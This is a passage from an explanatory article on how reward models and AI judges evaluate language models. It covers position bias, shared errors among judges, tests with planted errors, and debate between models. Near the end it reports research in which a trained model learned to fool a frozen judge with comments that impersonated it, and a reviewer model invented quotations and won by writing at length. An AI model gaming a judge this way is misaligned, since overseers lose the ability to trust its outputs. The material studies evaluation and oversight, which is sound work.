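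The reweighting may not explain most of this gain. The method also measures the penalty from the language model's latest version instead of the original, which lets the model move further. In a single-run comparison, this change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. The reweighting was also very mild, because Ackermann and colleagues raised the weights to the power 0.001 to keep them stable. A pair 1,000 times as likely under the new model therefore counted less than 1% more.

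Retraining can't correct mistakes that the annotators themselves make. If friendly but dangerous advice persuades them, new comparisons will reinforce the error. Retraining can also miss rare failures. Wolf and colleagues collected two answers to each of 1,000 prompts per round, and a sample of 2,000 answers has an 82% chance of missing a failure that occurs once in 10,000 answers.

In each round, developers train the reward model on the previous language model's answers, then use it to train the next language model, whose answers nobody has yet judged. Before relying on the reward model's scores for the final language model, a developer should therefore collect one more set of human judgements comparing that model's answers with the reference's.

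## AI judges

Unlike a reward model, an AI judge usually needs no preference data, and developers can change its criteria by rewriting its instructions. Developers use AI judges to test models and, increasingly, to provide the reward in training. A judge that detects no flaw in an answer, or no difference between two answers, may have missed one.

### Four formats and their null results

Developers use judges in four main ways:

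- **Single scores:** the judge reads one answer and gives it a mark, such as 7 out of 10.
- **Pairwise choices:** the judge reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one, sometimes with the option of a tie.
- **Rubrics:** the judge checks an answer against a list of criteria, such as "states the deadline for returns".
- **Critiques:** the judge looks for faults in an answer and describes any it finds.

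In each format, a null result is one that shows no difference or no problem.

| Format | Null result | Another possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Single score | The model and the reference get the same average | Strengths in some answers offset faults in others |
| Pairwise choice | A tie, or a 50% win rate | The judge chooses by position or at random |
| Rubric | Both answers meet every criterion | The list leaves out the difference |
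| Critique | No fault found | The judge missed the fault or didn't mention it |

An AI judge may give two answers 8 out of 10 each and still prefer one when it has to choose. Because scores and pairwise verdicts can disagree in this way, *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) treats them as separate properties of a judge, along with how consistently the judge repeats a verdict and how far it agrees with other judges.

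A judge's critique can also omit an error that the judge avoided. In *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (2026), eight language models ruled on court cases in which a lawyer's argument contained a planted error. The error reached only 2.9% of 3,832 rulings, but the models named and rejected it just 9% of the time, or 25% when instructed to confront such errors. A developer who read only the rulings would usually not have learned of the lawyer's mistake.

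### How unequal answers reach a 50% win rate

Many judges have a position bias, meaning they tend to prefer whichever answer comes first, or whichever comes second. Suppose a shop asks a judge to compare its staff's replies with its chatbot's and always shows the staff's reply first. In 40% of pairs, the judge picks the second reply regardless of content. In the other 60%, it judges by content and prefers the staff's reply five times out of six. The staff win 0.6 × 5/6 = 50% of the comparisons, which looks like a tie.

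If the shop showed the staff's reply second, the staff would win 90%. Averaging the two orders gives 70%, which reveals the difference but still understates it. In general, if position alone decides a share f of the verdicts and the reference wins a share w of the rest, the average over both orders is

win rate = ½ + (1 − f)(w − ½)

Random verdicts pull the win rate towards 50% in the same way. If f were 80% in this example, the staff would win only 56.7% of comparisons, and a test with 100 comparisons would detect that difference less than 40% of the time.

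Developers can measure a judge's position bias by showing it each pair in both orders and counting how often it picks the same position twice. A judge that chose at random would do so 50% of the time. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) tested four judges that had to choose a winner and found rates from 24% for GPT-OSS-120b to 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found rates between 25% and 76% in three smaller models, and *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) found a rate of 56% for GPT-5.2 on one set of long texts.

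The direction of the bias also varies. *BayesJudge* (2026) examined 908 comparisons in which the order of the answers affected Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict. The model chose the answer shown second in both orders in 794 of them, and the answer shown first in both orders in one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash showed little overall preference for either position.

These figures may exaggerate how much the bias matters when ranking models. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that inconsistent verdicts come mostly from pairs of similar quality, which matter least for ranking. If two answers are equally good, letting their order decide the verdict does no harm. But those close pairs are the ones that matter for judging whether a chatbot has caught up with the staff.

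Letting a judge declare a tie helps to separate equal answers from arbitrary choices, but it doesn't remove the bias from answer order. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), eight judges could declare a tie, and swapping the answers still produced an inconsistent verdict 31% of the time on average. A developer should therefore report how often the same answer wins in both orders, how often the judge declares a tie in both, and how often its verdict depends on the order. A 50% win rate can come from pairs that tie in both orders or from pairs whose winner changes with the order, and the first is much better evidence of equal quality.

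A judge may also be too weak to distinguish the models it compares. *Pretraining on the Test Set Is No Longer All You Need* (2025) ran the same tournament between four language models seven times, each time with a different judge. Six judges ranked the models identically, but the weakest judge, Mistral 7B, failed to tell them apart.

### What "no fault found" is worth

Suppose 10% of a model's answers contain a flaw. A judge catches 40% of flaws and wrongly flags 5% of sound answers. Out of 1,000 answers:

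| | Flagged | No fault found | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Sound | 45 | 855 | 900 |

The judge finds no fault in 915 answers, 60 of which are flawed. A clean verdict therefore lowers the chance of a flaw from 10% to about 6.6% (60/915).

Bayes' rule gives the same result in terms of odds, the chance of a flaw divided by the chance of none. The odds start at 1 to 9. A clean verdict multiplies them by

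(chance of a clean verdict if flawed) / (chance of a clean verdict if sound) = 0.60/0.95 = 0.63

Ten judges with the same error rates could do much better if they made their errors independently. Each clean verdict would then multiply the odds of a flaw by 0.63, so ten would multiply them by 0.01 and lower the chance of a flaw to about 0.1%. But 40% of sound answers would get a flag from at least one judge.

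If the ten judges share all their errors, the last nine verdicts only repeat the first, and the chance of a flaw stays at 6.6%. Running one judge ten times is close to this, because repetition corrects random slips but doesn't reveal a flaw that the judge misses every time.

### Judges that share their mistakes

Different language models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. Agreement was higher between models from the same company and between more accurate models, even those from different companies.

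A judge therefore tends to approve errors it would have made. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, that model overrated most of the less accurate ones, especially those from the same company. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their correct answers wrong whenever its own were wrong.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the effect on a panel of nine models from seven families. The judges decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. A standard formula converts k judges whose errors have an average correlation φ into an effective number of independent judges:

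k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here the correlation φ was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones. Adding more judges with the same correlation can't raise that number above 1/φ, or about 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. Nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never have all been wrong together.

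Kohli deliberately included many sentences on which people disagree, so some of these shared "errors" may be reasonable readings. But *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found judges making the same errors even on medical answers where the physicians were unanimous, so ambiguity can't explain all of them. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, report a lower average correlation of 0.21 for ten judges, which makes them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges.

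The average correlation between judges' errors doesn't determine how often all the judges miss the same flaw. Suppose three judges are each wrong half the time, and the errors of any two are uncorrelated. If all three err independently, they are all wrong one time in eight. But suppose there are four equally likely cases: only the first judge is wrong, only the second, only the third, or all three. Each judge is still wrong half the time and each pair is still uncorrelated, but all three are wrong one time in four. If the four equally likely cases are instead that no judge is wrong or that exactly two are, for each of the three possible pairs, the same conditions hold but all three are never wrong together.

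Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves the general point and measures it for 67 models that answered mathematics problems. All 67 were wrong on 5.2% of the problems, so no vote among them could have produced the right answer to those. That share is more than twice the 2.3% that a standard statistical model predicted from the pairwise correlations, though the 5.2% figure is uncertain because it is based on only 17 problems.

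Such blind spots matter a lot in the example with ten judges. The table assumes that each judge still catches 40% of flaws overall, but that no judge can detect certain flaws. False alarms remain independent, except in the last row.

| Errors of the ten judges | Chance of a flaw after ten clean verdicts |
|---|---|
| Independent | 0.1% |
| 5% of flaws invisible to all | 1.0% |
| 30% of flaws invisible to all | 5.3% |
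| Completely shared | 6.6% |

Majority voting can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer 98.4% of the time, but voting provided no way to identify which one.

### Tests with planted errors

A developer needs to know a judge's detection rate and false-alarm rate to decide how much to trust its verdict that an answer has no errors. Researchers measure both rates by showing the judge sound answers and copies with planted errors, which serve as positive controls.

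In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, Ghafouri (2026) took 193 correct records of AI agents working with simulated patient files and made 416 faulty versions by changing one thing at a time, such as the patient, the dose or a required laboratory test. Six judges assessed the faulty versions.

When the judges saw only the agent's final answer, they flagged 56% of the correct records and about the same share of the faulty ones. In a test without the correct records, they would have seemed to catch more than half the errors, even though their verdicts carried no information about which records were faulty. When they saw all the agent's actions and the responses from the patient files, individual judges caught between 71% and 96% of the errors and wrongly flagged 1% to 14% of the correct records.

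The average detection rate was 84%, but it was only 49% for laboratory values that the agent had misreported. If 10% of records are faulty and the false-alarm rate is 6%, a clean verdict reduces the chance of a fault to 1.9% at the 84% detection rate, but only to 5.7% at the 49% rate. Ghafouri also reviewed 40 "safe" verdicts and found nine in which the judge's explanation described a contradiction between the reported value and the file.

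Judges find missing information particularly hard to notice. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges given the transcript of a medical consultation could find errors in notes of it. Each of their 500 pairs of notes contained a sound note and a copy with one error. Eight versions of the judge scored the faulty copy lower in 79–94% of pairs when something had been added or altered, but in only 50–63% when a fact was missing, where chance is 50%. Nothing in a note shows what it leaves out, just as no image from a generator that never draws people shows that people are missing.

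Rewording the instructions and taking votes did not solve this. Having the judge first list the facts in the transcript, then look for each one in the note, helped. The more sensitive of two such methods found 36.9% of omissions with 6.2% false alarms, which is close to the results for the judge in the worked example.

Judges also struggle with errors in long technical documents. In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) inserted errors into machine-learning papers, with each error invalidating a main claim. GPT 5, the best of five models from 2025, located the error in 39.1% of 713 cases when it could name ten suspicious passages, and in 19.2% when it could name three. In *EngTrace* (2025), judges of engineering solutions showed no sign of favouring their own model family, but each accepted at least 90% of the incorrect steps it saw in most models' work.

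### Why judges can still be useful

Checking an answer is often easier than producing one. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested several models on programming and logic problems. The models solved 60–74% of the problems but correctly classified 76–91% of proposed solutions as right or wrong. Part of this gap is due to chance, because a random guess is often right on a yes-or-no question but almost never produces a working program.

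Developers can also raise a judge's detection rate by giving it better evidence. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), judges without the source document reached at most 58.7% balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on sound and on faulty answers. With the document, every judge reached at least 77.5%. In another comparison in the paper, a Gemini model with the source did better than Claude Opus without it.

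Tools help if they catch errors that the judge misses. Ghafouri's rule-based checker caught 71% of the planted errors, a majority of the six judges caught 87%, and together they caught 97%. The checker missed every wrong medical code, but the judges caught nearly all of them. Adding more judges helped little because their errors largely overlapped.

A judge also has to use the tool properly. In *From Prose to Properties* (2026), a judge looked for faults planted in the evidence for research claims. Giving it a calculator didn't raise its detection rate, and it rarely used the calculator's result. On the 447 sets of evidence that it finished both ways, it found 318 of 484 faults with the calculator and 307 without. Across all sets, it found more faults without the calculator, because it failed to finish some sets with it. Its verdicts also varied more when it had the calculator. Over five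 runs, it gave the same verdict every time on 259 of 504 sets with the calculator and 396 without.

### Weaker judges and stronger models

As models improve, developers may have to rely on judges less capable than the models they assess. One proposal is debate, in which capable models argue for and against an answer and a weaker judge decides. Proponents hope a model can point out a flaw that the judge would not have found but can verify.

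Elasky and colleagues compared debate with consultancy, in which a model defends its own answer and nobody replies. In the debates, a second copy of the model reviewed the answer and said whether it agreed. The judge saw the problem and the arguments, then decided whether the answer was correct. The scores average how well the judge identified right answers and how well it identified wrong ones.

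| Task | Model | Judge | Gain from debate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.7 |

The first gain fell to 7.3 points when the judge was given simpler instructions. In the three successful pairings, debate reduced the share of wrong answers the judge accepted by 7 to 10 points.

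Debate helped when the reviewer was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked the reviewer's claims. In the gpt-oss pairing, neither condition held. The judge worked through the problem itself in 67–82% of its correct verdicts without a reviewer, but in 16–31% with one. In the rest, it mostly summarised the arguments. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, but a developer can test both conditions before relying on debate.

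The reviewer's first statement produced nearly all the benefit, and further rounds of argument changed almost nothing. One independent critique may therefore be enough for assessing finished answers.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) compared human and AI judges in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued over statements about little-known scientific and technological developments. Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser arguing for one side did not improve it. The accuracy of a jury that weighted votes by confidence rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

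Results for AI judges were mixed. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a change that could be due to chance. The accuracy of three other proprietary models changed little. These judges already answered most questions correctly without debate, so they had less to gain from it than people did. Increasing AI panels from three judges to seven made no significant difference. Discussion among the judges improved accuracy only in seven-member panels of different models, from 58.3% to 64.3%.

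### Labels that the judge helped to produce

Developers usually validate a judge by comparing its verdicts with human labels. The comparison is circular if the judge influenced those labels.

Suppose a person and a judge each label 100 answers and disagree on 20. The person rechecks those 20 and adopts the judge's label for 12. Agreement rises from 80% to 92%, although the judge is no better than before. Nobody rechecked the other 80 answers, so if the person and the judge both missed the same flaw in six of them, those six still count as agreement.

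*Refusing the Impossible* (2026), which tests whether language models invent software that doesn't exist, used a similar procedure. The researchers labelled 138 responses without seeing the judge's verdicts, then re-examined every disagreement. The judge agreed with the resulting labels 94% of the time. The second look probably made the labels more accurate, but it also means that 94% isn't an independent measure of the judge. Reporting the agreement before the second look and re-examining a random sample of the agreements too would give a fairer picture. (For a different set of labels, the researchers labelled 30 responses without seeing the judge's verdicts, and 29 matched.)

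The problem is worse when models carry out every step of a study. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026) warns about studies in which a single model rewrites a text, answers questions from it and scores the result. It recommends using different model families for writing and judging, hiding from the judge which version is which, and checking a sample against human labels. Using different families only partly solves the problem, because they share errors too.

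Tests that use planted errors can also be circular. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT 5 inserted the errors in *FLAWS*, and an automated method checked whether a model had found them. The benchmark can't measure how well judges detect mistakes that neither model would generate.

Human labels also need checking. Fox and colleagues compared two public collections of clinicians' notes with the consultation transcripts and found an average of 10.7 important discrepancies per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other. An AI judge that disagrees with one of these notes might well be right.

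### Training judge and model against each other

A model trained to score well with a fixed judge can learn to exploit the judge's errors, just as it can with a reward model. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) studied this with mathematics problems. They trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash, using the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a frozen judge. The judge saw each solution but not the correct answer.

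The judge approved more and more solutions, even after their accuracy had begun to fall. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of the solutions contained passages such as comments that impersonated the judge. The judge's own assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

Kenton and colleagues then trained the same model as both a solver and a reviewer that criticised the solution. If the judge approved a solution in 6 out of 8 attempts, the solver's reward was 0.75 and the reviewer's was 0.25. The judge remained accurate for much longer, and the solver largely kept its gains. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the reviewer and 77.3% when a program checked the answers.

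The reviewer could exploit the judge too. Without a word limit, it won almost every time by writing at length. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning, the reviewer invented quotations from the solution, and the judge often accepted them. Letting the solver reply partly made up for the weaker judge. In another experiment, a reviewer given the correct labels in training learned to recognise wrong solutions but was slow to learn how to convince the judge of the truth.

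A steady win rate was also hard to interpret, because it could mean that the solver and reviewer had both stopped improving or that both were improving equally fast. Kenton and colleagues therefore matched solvers with reviewers from earlier and later in training. Both improved at first and then seemed to level off.

A more ambitious proposal is to keep training the judge alongside the model, as in a GAN, with people's examples of good behaviour as the reference. Each new trick the model tried would become an example of what to reject. But the judge would also learn to reject good answers that differ from the reference examples. Many standards may also fit the same examples, and nothing in the training ensures that the judge will learn the one people intended.

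Developers who try this can keep some human-labelled answers and planted errors out of training and test the judge on them after every round. If the judge finds fewer faults in the model's answers but still catches as many planted errors and raises no more false alarms, the model has probably improved in those respects. If it also catches fewer planted errors, at least part of the apparent improvement may come from the judge getting worse.
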